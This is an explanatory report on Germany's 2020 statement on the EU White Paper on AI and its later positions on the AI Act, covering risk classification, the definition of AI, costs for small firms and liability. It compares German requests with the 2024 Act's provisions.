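# Germany's response to the EU White Paper on AI and to the 2021 AI Act proposal

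## The White Paper, the AI Act proposal and who answers for Germany

In mid-2020 the German federal government, the Bundesregierung, responded to the European Commission's first plans for regulating artificial intelligence (AI) with a 28-page statement. The Commission turned those plans into a draft law in April 2021, but the government filed no formal opinion on the draft before the federal election that September. Germany's early position on what became the EU's AI Act is therefore found largely in its reply to a consultation paper, written about ten months before the Commission published the draft law's articles.

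### The White Paper

In the EU, the European Commission drafts laws, and the Council (the governments of the member states) and the European Parliament negotiate and adopt them. The Commission often consults on a new subject before drafting a law. For AI, it did so by publishing the *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (COM(2020) 65), a set of policy options, on 19 February 2020. The White Paper does not cover military uses of AI.

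The paper has two halves. The first, on an "ecosystem of excellence", covers money, research and skills. Investors and public bodies put about €3.2 billion into AI in Europe in 2016, compared with roughly €12.1 billion in North America and €6.5 billion in Asia. The Commission wanted to attract more than €20 billion a year over the following decade. It also planned a "lighthouse" research centre and testing sites. Every member state would have at least one "digital innovation hub", highly specialised in AI, to advise smaller firms.

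The second half, on an "ecosystem of trust", deals with law. EU rules on data protection, discrimination, consumer rights and product safety already applied to AI, but the Commission saw problems with relying on them. Opaque systems make it hard to check whether anyone is obeying the rules. Product safety law mainly covers dangers present when a product goes on sale, whereas software changes afterwards through updates or learning. That law generally did not cover services, and it was unclear whether it covered software sold on its own. The Commission concluded that a new law specifically on AI might be necessary, partly because member states had begun to set up their own schemes.

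The White Paper of February 2020 proposed a risk-based approach for that law, in which duties grow with the harm a system could do. It distinguished only between high-risk systems and all others. High-risk systems would have to meet mandatory requirements before anyone could sell or use them. These covered training data, record-keeping, information for users, robustness and accuracy, and human oversight, with special rules for remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance by comparing their faces or other bodily traits with a database). Other systems would be subject only to existing law, but their makers could apply for a voluntary quality label, whose conditions would bind any firm that used it.

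### The two-condition test

A great deal then depended on which systems counted as high-risk. The Commission proposed two conditions, and a system had to meet both:

1. **The sector is risky.** The law would contain a complete list of sectors in which significant risks are likely, given what people typically do there. The Commission's examples were healthcare, transport, energy and parts of the public sector, such as asylum, border control, the courts and social security. It would review the list from time to time.
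2. **The intended use is risky.** Within a listed sector, the particular use must also be likely to cause significant risks. Signs of this would be legal or similarly serious effects on someone's rights, a danger of injury, death or significant damage, or effects that people cannot reasonably avoid.

The Commission gave the example of a hospital's appointment scheduling system. It meets the first condition because healthcare is on the list, but fails the second because a fault in it will not normally do serious harm. Software that reads scans in the same hospital would presumably meet both. A system in an unlisted sector fails the first condition regardless of how people use it.

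The advantage of this design is that a firm outside the listed sectors would know at once that the new duties did not apply to it. But the Commission also named uses that would always count as high-risk, whatever the sector: recruitment and other situations affecting workers' rights, and remote biometric identification and other intrusive surveillance. It was also considering some applications that affect consumers. The German government saw the need for such exceptions as a reason to rethink the test.

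### Conformity assessment

The Commission proposed to verify compliance through conformity assessment, in which the maker or an outside body checks that a product meets legal requirements before it goes on the market. Manufacturers of machinery, toys and medical devices have long used such procedures. For AI, the check could include testing, inspection or certification, and could cover the algorithms and the data sets used in development. It would become part of any assessment a product already went through, but the EU might have to create a new procedure for other products. Systems that keep learning in use might need repeated assessments. If a system failed the check because of its training data, the maker might have to retrain it in the EU.

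The German government supported a mandatory assessment for high-risk systems. It saw no requirement that had to be excluded from the assessment, whereas the Commission thought the duty to provide information was generally unsuited to verification in advance. The government wanted companies to get all necessary approvals in one place and suggested considering a central body to certify AI used by security authorities. It also raised the possibility of exemptions for research, for trials that only evaluate a system, and for emergencies such as a pandemic, when a product might need to be launched quickly and perhaps temporarily.

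### From plan to law

The Commission presented its draft regulation on AI, COM(2021) 206, on 21 April 2021. An EU regulation applies directly in every member state, without having to be written into national law. In the accompanying communication, the Commission called the package a milestone for both halves of its White Paper strategy. The Council and the Parliament negotiated for about three years, and the draft became law in 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the AI Act. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate at least one market surveillance authority and one notifying authority (the office that approves outside bodies for conformity assessments), as the state of Hessen noted in its comments on Germany's implementing bill.

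### Who speaks for Germany

Only the federal government speaks for Germany in the Council, but the Bundestag, the elected parliament, and the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the federal states, can adopt their own opinions. The Bundesrat passed a resolution on algorithms and digital sovereignty on 15 May 2020. In September the governing parliamentary groups, the conservative CDU/CSU and the Social Democrats, tabled the Bundestag motion *Zukunftstechnologie Künstliche Intelligenz als Erfolgsfaktor für ein starkes und innovatives Europa* (2020), which called on the government to press several points in the negotiations. One was a third pillar beside excellence and trust, an "ecosystem of agility" with more room for experiment. The government did not include this pillar in its own statement, but it did ask for regulatory sandboxes, in which firms can try out new systems under relaxed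 rules.

No single ministry in the German government is responsible for AI. When the government needs a position on EU policy, one ministry, or sometimes two, leads and drafts the text. The other ministries whose fields it affects comment on the draft, and once they agree, it goes out in the name of the whole government. Disputes between ministries can delay it.

The national AI strategy of November 2018, which the economics, research and labour ministries ran jointly, shows how many bodies contribute to such a text. For the key points paper that preceded it, the Bundesregierung drew on preparatory work by the ministries, recommendations from a specialist forum in March 2017 and an expert hearing held at the chancellor's invitation in May 2018. Further hearings and a consultation of national associations were to follow before the cabinet adopted the strategy. A year later, the progress report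 by the Bundesregierung (2019) still listed measures by ministry, with advice on AI at digital hubs under the Economics Ministry (then abbreviated BMWi) and a national training strategy under the labour and research ministries together. The Bundesregierung (2020) added further measures in an update in December 2020. The first paragraphs of the statement on the White Paper repeat the strategy's aim of making Germany and Europe a leading location for AI.

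### Who wrote the 2020 statement, and when

Neither the statement nor the press coverage of it names the ministries that drafted it. The statement is undated and unsigned.

The best clue is a reply from the Economics Ministry. On 9 March 2021 Elisabeth Winkelmeier-Becker, one of its parliamentary state secretaries (junior ministers), answered the Bundesrat's resolution of May 2020 on behalf of the whole government. Her reply (Bundesregierung, 2021) repeats several sentences of the 2020 statement almost word for word, including the demand that requirements place no disproportionate burden on small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs, in EU usage firms with fewer than 250 staff and limited turnover or assets). The government also promised to negotiate constructively on the draft law due that April.

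By early 2021 the Economics Ministry was writing to the Bundesrat about AI regulation on behalf of the whole government, using language from the statement. That makes a leading role in 2020 plausible but falls well short of proof, since any ministry could draw on an agreed government text, and the ministry that sends a letter may not have written it. In September 2019, for instance, the research ministry sent parliament the government's answer to a written question on the AI strategy (Bundesregierung, 2019), although the first item in the question concerned what the Economics Ministry had done.

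The Bundesregierung statement reads like the work of several authors. A sentence on the minimum requirements for IT systems that manufacturers should specify is repeated within the same paragraph. The Commission appears under its full name in most places and as KOM, the German abbreviation, in another. There is also a tension between the part on trust, where the government suggested rules on the burden of proof to help users and consumers, and the part on liability, where it was reluctant to change the burden of proof at all. This fits the usual procedure, in which different ministries supply passages on their own fields, but it does not show who had the lead.

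The date the statement reached Brussels is also unknown. The Commission had originally set 19 May 2020 as the closing date for comments. The earliest firm date for the statement is 1 July, when Global Government Forum's *Germany urges tightening of draft European AI regs* (2020) summarised it, drawing on a report by the news site Euractiv. Justicia's *Germany calls for tightened AI regulation at EU level* (2020) followed a day later. The drafters described the Covid-19 pandemic as current and the EU budget for the coming years as still open to cuts, which also points to spring or early summer.

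The press reports appeared the week Germany took over the six-month presidency of the Council. (Global Government Forum mistakenly called it the presidency of the Commission.) On 7 July the justice minister, Christine Lambrecht, presented the presidency's digital priorities to a committee of the European Parliament, according to Agence Europe's *Germany presents its digital priorities to European Parliament’s Committee on Legal Affairs* (2020). The Economics Ministry was evidently not the only ministry dealing with the subject.

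### What the statement contains

The first two of its three parts follow the White Paper's headings, each from A to H. The first, on excellence, is about five pages long, and the second, on trust, about twelve. The third, about eight pages long, responds to a separate Commission report on safety and liability that accompanied the White Paper. Because of this format, much of the text records agreement, and Germany's demands appear in passages that begin by expressing approval.

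In the part on excellence, the German government asked for enough money in the EU's digital, research and structural funds and warned that deep cuts would prolong Europe's dependence on foreign technology. It wanted the new research centre to be a decentralised network and opposed limiting each country to one digital innovation hub, since large countries need several to reach firms in every region. It also asked the Commission to consider a second joint European project on microelectronics.

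On trust, the government backed rules that would apply across the EU and cover public bodies as well as companies. It generally accepted the Commission's catalogue of requirements and mostly asked for more precision. For example, the White Paper did not specify in which cases firms would have to keep whole data sets, for how long, or which form of human oversight would be compulsory in which circumstances. The government wanted rules on training data to extend to test and evaluation data. The Commission had referred to data covering all scenarios relevant to avoiding danger, but the government thought it might be fairer to require only the recognisable and realistic ones. It was stricter than the Commission on IT security, calling a high mandatory standard for high-risk systems indispensable.

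In the third part, the government pointed out that product safety law addresses the manufacturer and stops applying when a product goes into operation. But only the operator, whom the law does not cover, can keep the data in good order while a system is running. The government therefore suggested linking the rules on selling products more closely with those on operating them. On liability, it saw little need for change beyond selected amendments to the EU's Product Liability Directive.

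Both press reports of early July presented the statement as a call for tighter regulation. That is accurate for the passages on risk, where the government doubted that existing law was enough for every system below the high-risk line, but less so for the whole statement. The government also asked for room for research, relief for SMEs and regulation that would promote innovation rather than hinder it.

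## Germany's case for more than two levels of risk

The German government accepted that duties should grow with risk, but it objected to having only two levels. In Part 2 of its 2020 statement, it asked for a finer classification that the Commission and the member states would develop together.

### The argument

The government doubted that every system below "high" risk should be left to existing law, because the Commission itself had written that neither general nor sector-specific law covers certain aspects of AI.

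This is a fair point, but it does not by itself justify a middle level. The Commission was also considering changes to existing law, for example on product safety, that would apply to lower-risk systems. The gaps might matter only where the stakes are high. The government gave no example of a medium-risk system that existing law handles badly. Its closest remark, in its comments on information duties, was that people often cannot tell whether a product uses AI.

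Germany also objected to the two-condition test, which on its own would exempt a dangerous use in an unlisted sector from the new requirements. The government agreed that the Commission's exceptions, such as recruitment, deserved particular attention. But it argued that if the test needed exceptions, the Commission should reconsider its definition of high risk and widen it if necessary.

The Commission offered its exceptions as illustrations, not as a closed list, so a firm in an unlisted sector could not be sure that it was outside the rules. This undercut the test's main advantage, which was that it was easier to apply than an open-ended assessment of risk. A short, closed list of exceptions might have preserved that advantage.

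The government asked for both an extra level of risk below "high" and a broader definition of "high". Doubts about existing law support adding the level, while the trouble with exceptions supports broadening the definition, which the Commission could do without adding any levels.

### The graded scheme

Under the German scheme, a system's risk level would depend on how severe and how likely the possible harm is. The government's list of interests at stake covered life and health, property, democratic processes, the environment and climate, and people's participation in social and economic life. It was wider than the White Paper's focus on safety, consumer rights and fundamental rights. Applications that cannot do harm would face no specific control. The classification would also have to take account of benefits to individuals and the public.

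The government did not specify how many levels the scheme should have, where the thresholds should lie, or which duties should apply at each level. It also did not explain how to combine severity with probability, for example whether a rare disaster should rank above a frequent nuisance. It wanted companies and authorities to be able to classify a system without much difficulty, but this would be hard if they had to weigh so many interests for each use.

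### Example: a recruitment tool and a spam filter

The German government mentioned staff selection and spam filters as everyday uses of AI but did not assign either a risk level. A retailer might use both, with one tool to rank job applicants and another to keep spam out of its inbox.

Under the White Paper, a retailer's recruitment tool and spam filter would probably both fail the first condition for high risk, because retail was not among the Commission's examples of risky sectors. The recruitment tool would be high-risk anyway, because the Commission made an exception for recruitment. The spam filter would be subject only to existing law. A hospital's spam filter would meet the first condition but fail the second, like the appointment scheduling system in the Commission's own example.

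Any placement of these tools under the German scheme is a reconstruction. A tool that ranks job applicants could keep people from getting jobs, perhaps because of their sex or origin, which is serious harm to their economic participation. The likelihood of that harm depends largely on the training data, and the government warned that data reflecting social inequalities can perpetuate or even amplify them. The tool would presumably fall at or near the top level without needing an exception. A simpler tool that only checks whether an application includes the right certificates might fall on a middle level, with lighter duties. The White Paper would have put both tools in the same class.

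The spam filter would be at or near the bottom. But a filter that hides an interview invitation does some harm, so the drafters would have to decide whether "no potential for harm" includes negligible harm.

The Commission's April 2021 draft of the AI Act had, in effect, four levels of risk. It banned a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities. High-risk systems had to meet the mandatory requirements. Some other systems, such as chatbots and deepfakes, were subject only to transparency duties. The rest faced no new duties, though their makers could sign up to voluntary codes of conduct. Annex III listed recruitment as a high-risk use, including tools for screening applications and evaluating candidates, whatever the employer's sector. The ranking tool was therefore high-risk under the general rule. The Commission gave spam filters as an example of minimal risk.

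### The duties Germany wanted

The government proposed a register of high-risk systems and a duty to report accidents and other incidents involving them, neither of which the Commission had proposed. It called the reporting arrangement a "vigilance system", a term used in the regulation of medicines and medical devices, where authorities collect reports of side effects and faults to find patterns. Like the Commission, it wanted authorities to have access to algorithms and training data after an accident, and it asked for the same access in other justified cases.

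The German government also said that data sets for training, testing or evaluation should be correct, up to date, representative and complete, judged against the purpose and setting of the particular system. To detect discrimination, inspectors could sometimes examine a system's results instead of the data set, but only if suitable tests exist, and the government did not name any. In law enforcement, it considered keeping the data sets indispensable so that people could later trace distortions and wrong decisions. It said records should also show which version of the data and software was in use.

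AI systems often classify data by features that a person would not use, which creates vulnerabilities that people find hard to spot. Conventional IT security methods are inadequate for models with millions of adjustable parameters, so the government called for new methods. It also said systems would need protection against attackers who try to extract data from them or feed them corrupted data.

Germany wanted human overseers to be able to question an AI system's results and to switch it off or change how it works at any time. It also wanted a human to be able to make the final decision, except in sectors where that is impractical, as is likely in autonomous driving.

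High-risk systems would need a conformity assessment before sale and another after any substantial change. For products that already had a conformity assessment procedure, only the substantive requirements would change.

For low-risk systems, the government supported the Commission's voluntary quality label, with some changes. It wanted public authorities and associations to be able to apply as well as companies. The label should expire, so that holders have to renew it regularly. Bodies recognised across Europe would award it, national authorities would monitor it, and misuse would lead to enforceable penalties.

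### Security agencies, biometrics and supervision

The German government expected the register and the reporting duty to burden security agencies heavily, because their work involves high-risk systems almost exclusively. It suggested that the central body it had proposed for certifying these agencies' systems also keep their register, and it did not ask for an exemption. It left open whether anyone outside the security sector could consult that register.

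The government took no final position on remote biometric identification. The debate about whether to allow it at all, and about possible bans, was still going on. It said clear legal requirements would have to be in place before authorities could use such systems. It also pointed out that data protection law limits only the use of biometric systems, not their sale, and therefore suggested examining graded rules for the sale of those that consumers can run on their own phones.

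Supervision would stay with existing national authorities. Member states without such an authority would have to create one or give the task to another body. The German government supported an EU-level cooperation network, with one coordinating institution in each country.

Justice Minister Christine Lambrecht sounded more open to a European authority when she spoke to a European Parliament committee in July 2020. According to Bloomberg's *Europe May Need Agency for Artificial Intelligence, Germany Says* (2020), she called a European agency, "potentially with enforcement capacity", an idea worth thinking about. This does not strictly contradict the government's statement, which did not rule out an agency. But that agreed text placed enforcement with the member states, and Lambrecht was tentative, so her remark is weak evidence that Germany asked for an EU regulator.

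### The Data Ethics Commission's five levels

Germany already had a more detailed model. The federal government had set up an expert body, the Data Ethics Commission, on 18 July 2018, according to the BfDI, the federal data protection commissioner. In October 2019 the Data Ethics Commission recommended an EU regulation on algorithmic systems with five levels:

| Level | Potential for harm | Examples of measures |
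|---|---|---|
| 1 | Zero or negligible | No special measures |
| 2 | Some | Transparency duties, a published risk assessment, checks after launch |
| 3 | Regular or significant | Approval before use |
| 4 | Serious | Continuous oversight through a live interface |
| 5 | Untenable | Complete or partial ban |

The Data Ethics Commission, like the government in its later statement, based the level of risk on the severity and likelihood of harm. The Commission listed the factors to consider in more detail, including the number of people affected, whether the effects are reversible, how large a part the algorithm plays in the decision, and the operator's market power. It also wanted sectoral authorities to do most of the supervising, with support from a national centre of competence.

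The government's position closely resembles the advice it had commissioned from the Data Ethics Commission, but no source documents a direct link. The government did not mention the commission in its 2020 statement, and grading by severity and probability is standard in risk assessment.

vzbv's *Evaluierung* (2020) compares the two directly. vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations, had a seat on the Data Ethics Commission. It welcomed the government's call for finer grading but noted that the government had not adopted the five levels. It also criticised the government for writing only that labels telling people they are dealing with AI "may be necessary", and for not pressing for published risk assessments. In its *Evaluierung* (2021), vzbv still called the government too hesitant. It also found that the European Commission's draft defined high risk too narrowly and lacked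 independent checks in many cases.

The five levels had drawn objections from the start. *A.I. Regulation Is Coming Soon. Here’s What the Future May Hold* (Meyer, 2019) quoted Eline Chivot of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that usually opposes heavy regulation of technology, as saying that such rules were a blueprint for failing in the digital economy. The non-profit AlgorithmWatch welcomed some of the ideas but pointed out that several of the thousands of existing systems might fall between categories. Each added level creates another boundary where a system's classification can be disputed.

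### The Bundestag motion and calls for lighter rules

In September 2020 the coalition groups asked in their Bundestag motion for a review of whether two risk levels were enough, taking into account the advice of the Data Ethics Commission and of parliament's own inquiry on AI. They were more cautious than the government, which had already concluded that two were too few. The groups agreed that ratings should reflect both the severity and the probability of harm, and added that the same application can carry different risks depending on how people use it. They wanted to consider self-regulation or co-regulation for low-risk uses and, as a general principle, opposed higher hurdles for AI than for other technologies.

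The two texts are similar on other points. The groups wanted to consider a duty to report high-risk uses to the authorities, and their passage on IT security repeats the government's wording almost exactly. They were openly sceptical of a central EU supervisor, two months after Lambrecht had suggested one.

The internet industry association eco thought that even this went too far. In *Artificial Intelligence* (eco Association, 2020), its chair, Oliver Süme, urged parliament to refrain from "blanket ex-ante regulation", meaning requirements that everyone must meet before launch. Neither the motion nor the government's statement proposed this, since both tied checks before launch to high-risk systems. The association also cited a study it had co-authored, estimating that nationwide use of AI could raise German GDP by more than 13 percent by 2025. That figure does not show how much of the potential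 gain regulation would prevent.

Other governments also pressed for lighter rules. In October 2020, ministers from Denmark and 13 other EU member states published a joint position paper, *Innovative and Trustworthy AI*. The other signatories were Belgium, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Finland, France, Ireland, Latvia, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Spain and Sweden. Germany did not sign, but its absence alone does not prove that it disagreed, because it held the Council presidency at the time and the presidency is expected to mediate.

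Denmark and 13 other EU member states, like Germany, thought that sector and use were not enough to identify serious risk, and wanted to consider impact and probability too. But they feared that the Commission's test would class too many systems as high-risk, while Germany feared that it would miss some. They wanted high-risk AI to be "the exception rather than the rule", and favoured voluntary labels, self-regulation and standards as a supplement to existing law. Germany also liked the voluntary label, but doubted that existing law was enough for all the systems not classed as high-risk.

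In late June, by contrast, more than 120 researchers had urged the Commission in an open letter to resist any attempt by industry to weaken the rules, Global Government Forum reported.

### What the 2024 Act adopted

The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, met most of the German requests on risk and supervision, though some only in part.

| Germany's request in 2020 | AI Act of 2024 |
|---|---|
| More than two levels | Yes: bans, high-risk systems, transparency duties, and no new product requirements for the rest |
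| Grading by severity and probability | Partly: the legal definition of risk combines them, but fixed lists of products and uses decide most cases |
| Environment and climate among the protected interests | Partly: serious environmental damage is a reportable incident, but no listed use is high-risk on environmental grounds alone |
| Register of high-risk systems | Largely: it covers most listed uses, but not AI in products that already have their own safety law |
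| Incident reporting | Yes: normally within 15 days of the maker learning of a serious incident |
| Rules for test data, IT security and human oversight | Yes |
| Conformity assessment before sale, using existing procedures | Yes, but makers of most systems on the list of uses carry out the check themselves |
| Time-limited voluntary label | No: voluntary codes of conduct instead |
| Central register body for security agencies | No: police, migration and border systems go into a non-public section of the EU database |
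| National supervision with one coordinating body | Yes, except for general-purpose models |

The overlap does not prove German influence, since the Data Ethics Commission and others had asked for many of the same things.

The German government had left the question of biometrics open, but the Act bans the police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public places, with exceptions for purposes such as finding missing persons and preventing terrorist attacks.

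The Act also moved closer to the German idea of judging each use in context. Under Article 6(3), a system whose use is listed as high-risk can be exempted if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. A tool that only sorts incoming applications by format could qualify. The retailer's ranking tool would almost certainly remain high-risk, because the exemption never applies to systems that profile people.

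The Commission became responsible for supervising general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. It acts through its new AI Office and can impose fines. For these models, the office has the European enforcement capacity that Lambrecht had thought worth considering, although it is not a separate agency.

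## The definition of AI, the burden on small firms, and liability

A system's risk level matters only if the law counts the system as AI. In its 2020 statement, the German government asked for a definition of AI that would cover as many applications as possible. It also asked the Commission not to place a disproportionate burden on small firms, but did not discuss how the two requests fit together.

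### The definition Germany asked for

The government wrote that existing attempts to define AI, including one by the EU's High-Level Expert Group (52 experts who advised the Commission on AI from 2018), went in the right direction. It wanted more precise and concrete terms that would work in a statute and still leave room for technical change, but it did not draft a definition of its own.

The expert group had described AI systems as human-designed systems that pursue a complex goal by perceiving their surroundings through data, interpreting the data, reasoning about it and deciding on the best action. They can follow symbolic rules or learn a numerical model. This is a reasonable explanation of the field, but a firm cannot tell from it how complex a goal has to be, or when a calculation becomes reasoning.

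Germany's wishes are hard to satisfy together because general terms make a definition broad and durable, while precision usually requires a list, which goes out of date. Germany also differed from most respondents to the White Paper consultation, who, according to the European Commission, wanted the definition to be narrow as well as clear.

### The 2021 list of techniques

The Commission's solution was to combine a general definition with a list. Under Article 3 of the AI Act proposal, software counted as AI if it met two conditions:

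- Its developers had used at least one technique listed in Annex I.
- It could pursue goals set by humans by generating outputs, such as predictions, recommendations or decisions, that influence its surroundings.

Annex I listed three groups of techniques. The first was machine learning, and the second was logic- and knowledge-based approaches, including expert systems, which apply rules written by specialists. The third covered statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation (which revises probabilities as new data comes in), and search and optimisation methods. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum*, the list was meant to provide legal certainty. Article 4 would have let the Commission update it without a new law, as long as any additions resembled the techniques already listed.

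This looked close to what Germany had asked for, but the list was imprecise because "statistical approaches" could cover most of statistics. A spreadsheet that forecasts next month's sales by extending a trend line would arguably have met both conditions.

German banks and industry associations objected that the proposal's definition of AI covered ordinary software. Banks use logistic regression, a statistical method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, to predict whether a borrower will default. The proposal would have classified these models as AI and listed credit scoring as a high-risk use, so banks would have had to meet the full set of requirements for a method they had used for decades.

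Bitkom (2021), the association of Germany's digital industry, called the definition "extremely broad" and wanted to delete "statistical approaches" and "inference and deductive engines" from Annex I. The BDI, the federation of German industries, also considered the definition too broad. Bitkom's deletions would have helped with the scorecard, but the definition would still have covered a lot of older software because expert systems, Bayesian estimation and optimisation methods would have stayed in Annex I.

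Bitkom also wanted to keep the White Paper's two-condition test for high risk, which the German government had asked the Commission to reconsider. On both questions, the government in 2020 had favoured a wider scope than Germany's digital industry did a year later.

### The 2024 definition and the Commission's guidelines

The lawmakers dropped the annex. Article 3(1) of the AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with "varying levels of autonomy", may adapt after deployment, and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" that can influence physical or virtual environments.

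Most of these elements exclude very few systems. Under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), a system is autonomous enough if it produces an output that no human has controlled or exactly specified, even when a person enters all the data. Adaptation is optional, which leaves inference as the main filter. The recitals (the explanatory part of the law) exclude systems that only execute rules written entirely by people.

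In its examples, the European Commission classed a spam filter that has learned from labelled emails and an early expert system for medical diagnosis as AI, but not a database query, a sales dashboard or a forecast that simply repeats last week's average temperature.

Other examples are harder to reconcile with the Commission's own list of techniques that can make software AI, which includes search methods and expert systems. The Commission excluded a chess program that searches through possible moves and scores the positions with a fixed formula, although this is a classic piece of AI research. It also excluded some machine learning, such as models that speed up weather simulations or allocate satellite bandwidth, reasoning that they only make established methods more efficient. The Commission treats many years of established use as one sign that software falls outside the definition.

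The banks could use that last point. Logistic regression appears in the guidelines' passage on excluded systems, but that passage is about improving mathematical optimisation, while a scorecard makes predictions about people, so it is still arguable whether a scorecard counts as AI. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

The 2024 definition meets the German request for openness to technical change, since nobody has to update a list. It is still broad, though narrower than the 2021 version. It falls furthest short of the German requests on precision. The European Commission's guidelines state that no exhaustive list of systems inside or outside the definition is possible, and that nobody should apply the definition mechanically. The guidelines also came late. The Commission approved the draft on 6 February 2025, four days after the definition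 began to apply, and adopted the final version that July.

### What Germany wanted for small firms

The principle of no disproportionate burden takes up one sentence of the 2020 statement. The government did not explain how to measure a burden or when it becomes disproportionate.

The German government considered conformity assessment a proven way for firms to get legal certainty, but also slow and expensive. It supported the Commission's idea of support structures and online tools for SMEs and non-profit organisations. These would be in addition to the single place for approvals and the extra innovation hubs in large countries. It wanted test centres to be open to SMEs and ideally to come with regulatory sandboxes.

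The government also wanted SMEs and organised civil society to have equal representation in standards bodies. Technical standards turn a general duty, such as adequate accuracy, into something a firm can test. A small firm without lawyers or an AI safety team depends on these standards more than a large one does. If large companies write them, the procedures may suit only those companies. Equal representation would not fully solve this, because a firm with 20 staff can rarely spare an engineer for years of committee meetings.

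The government asked for exemptions for research and evaluation. It also asked for leeway on research data, because such data cannot always be complete and representative, and building a suitable data set may itself be part of the research. It agreed with the Commission that each duty should fall on whoever is best placed to deal with the risk. This would help the many small firms that buy AI from others, though not those that make it.

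### What the rules would cost

The European Commission published its estimates with the AI Act proposal in April 2021. They refer to an average high-risk system worth about €170,000.

| Task | Who pays | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting the requirements | Maker | €6,000–7,000 per system |
| Verifying compliance | Maker | €3,000–7,500 per system |
| Human oversight, where appropriate | User | €5,000–8,000 per year |

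The maker would therefore pay €9,000 to €14,500, or roughly 5 to 9 percent of the system's value. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) estimated total compliance costs at €100 million to €500 million by 2025, excluding verification costs. The Commission expected 5 to 15 percent of all AI applications to be high-risk.

Critics disputed both the cost per system and the share. The dispute over cost was about the quality management system that makers of high-risk AI would need, which is a firm's set of documented procedures for controlling design, testing and later corrections. The Center for Data Innovation, the think tank that had opposed the Data Ethics Commission's five levels, calculated that a small business could have to pay up to €400,000 for a single high-risk product.

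CEPS (2021), the Brussels think tank whose study supplied the underlying numbers, called this figure too high. It had estimated that a new quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. A firm pays the full amount only if it has no such system yet, and later products cost less. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) also reported that Commission staff had left these costs out because most companies making AI already have quality management, and considered it "misleading" to include them.

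That assumption is plausible for a maker of medical devices, which needs quality management anyway, but much less so for a start-up with eight people and one recruitment tool. For the start-up, even the lower CEPS figure exceeds the value of the Commission's average system. A firm with ten high-risk products could spread the same cost across them, at about €19,000–33,000 each. The proposal allowed firms to scale their quality management to their size, so a very small firm would probably pay less than CEPS estimated. Still, the Commission's table omits what may be the largest cost for the firms Germany wanted to protect.

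The estimated share of high-risk systems was also uncertain. In *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act* (2022), Axel Voss, a German conservative member of the European Parliament, questioned the figure, which he gave as 10 percent, because he considered the definition of high-risk systems expansive. Voss, who was not speaking for the federal government, asked the Parliament's impact assessment unit for a substitute study.

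### A broad definition and a light burden

The two German requests are compatible if duties depend on what a system does. The government implicitly reconciled them through the graded risk scheme, under which a wide definition brings many systems within the law but harmless ones face no specific controls.

Suppose, for example, that 1,000 systems count as AI under a narrow definition, and 100 of them are high-risk. A broader definition adds another 1,000 simple programs. Most of these forecast sales or sort files, but 20 screen job applicants or borrowers, which makes them high-risk. The total burden grows because there are now 120 high-risk systems, yet their share of all AI systems falls from 10 to 6 percent. An estimate such as "5 to 15 percent" is therefore of little use for judging the burden unless the definition behind it is fixed.

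The dispute over breadth is about those 20 programs. A rejected applicant suffers the same harm whether a neural network or a simple formula ranked the applications, which is a good reason to include both. But a simple formula is easier to inspect, and existing discrimination and data protection law may be enough to deal with it. The government made neither argument.

A wide definition of AI still costs small firms money when duties are graded by risk. Each firm has to find out whether its software is AI and, if so, which level applies, even if it turns out to have no duties. Germany wanted more than two levels, which would add to this cost because some systems below "high" would also have duties. Combining a wide definition with graded duties works only if the lower levels are easy to identify and carry light duties, and the government had left both the levels and their duties open.

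The European Commission expects the "vast majority" of AI systems to face no requirements under the 2024 Act. If that is right, the broad definition of AI places little burden on most firms beyond an initial check of whether any requirements apply.

### Relief for SMEs in the proposal and the Act

The European Commission decided against exempting small firms. In its impact assessment, it argued that software scales so easily that a small company can affect millions of people, and that an exemption could seriously undermine trust in AI. It also expected SMEs to gain more than large companies from general trust in AI, because they cannot rely on a well-known brand. It conceded that SMEs would bear similar costs to large firms. Germany had not asked for a blanket exemption.

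Article 55 of the proposal contained the main relief for small firms. It would require member states to give small providers and start-ups priority access to sandboxes, inform them about the rules and, where appropriate, set up a channel for their questions. Fees for conformity assessment would have to reflect a firm's size.

This relief for small firms was limited. The proposal defined "small-scale" providers as micro and small enterprises, which excluded the medium-sized firms (50 to 249 staff) that the German request had covered. Member states did not have to set up sandboxes. The fee reduction helped only firms that paid an outside body to check their compliance, and makers of most systems on the high-risk list would check their own. Separately, the high-risk list exempted credit-scoring systems that small providers put into service for their own use.

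The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small digital companies across Europe, supported the aim of trustworthy AI but warned that conformity assessment could cost small firms too much. Like the German government, it wanted SMEs to have more say in standards. Bitkom was more concerned about the combined burden of overlapping duties, for instance where medical device law already applies. It also noted that the harmonised standards the proposal relied on did not exist yet, and urged the Commission to request them before the law was published.

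The Act of 2024 gives small firms considerably more than the proposal did:

- **Sandboxes:** every member state must provide access to at least one, and SMEs, now including medium-sized firms, have priority and normally pay nothing.
- **Paperwork:** SMEs can submit technical documentation in a simplified form, and most firms with fewer than ten staff can simplify parts of their quality management.
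- **Guidance:** the Commission's AI Office has to provide templates and an online information platform.
- **Fines:** the maximum for an SME is the lower of a fixed sum and a percentage of turnover, whereas for larger firms it is the higher.
- **Research:** the Act does not apply to systems made solely for scientific research, or to testing before a product goes on sale, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions.

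Germany got the online tools and most of the research exemptions it wanted. It did not get a single office for all approvals or equal seats in standards bodies, where member states only have to help SMEs take part. The relief reduces the work of proving compliance, but a small firm's high-risk system must still meet the same requirements for data, accuracy and oversight as anyone else's. The simplified quality management partly addresses the criticism of the cost estimates, but a company with 30 staff does not qualify for it.

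### Liability: software as a product

The AI Act does not determine who compensates the victim when an AI system causes harm. The Commission left this to separate rules, and Germany dealt with it in the third part of its 2020 statement.

Under the EU's Product Liability Directive of 1985, a manufacturer is liable for damage from a defective product even if it was not at fault. It was unclear whether software sold on its own was a product. The German government wanted the directive to make clear that software is a product, whether or not it comes with a physical object, and to continue to exclude services.

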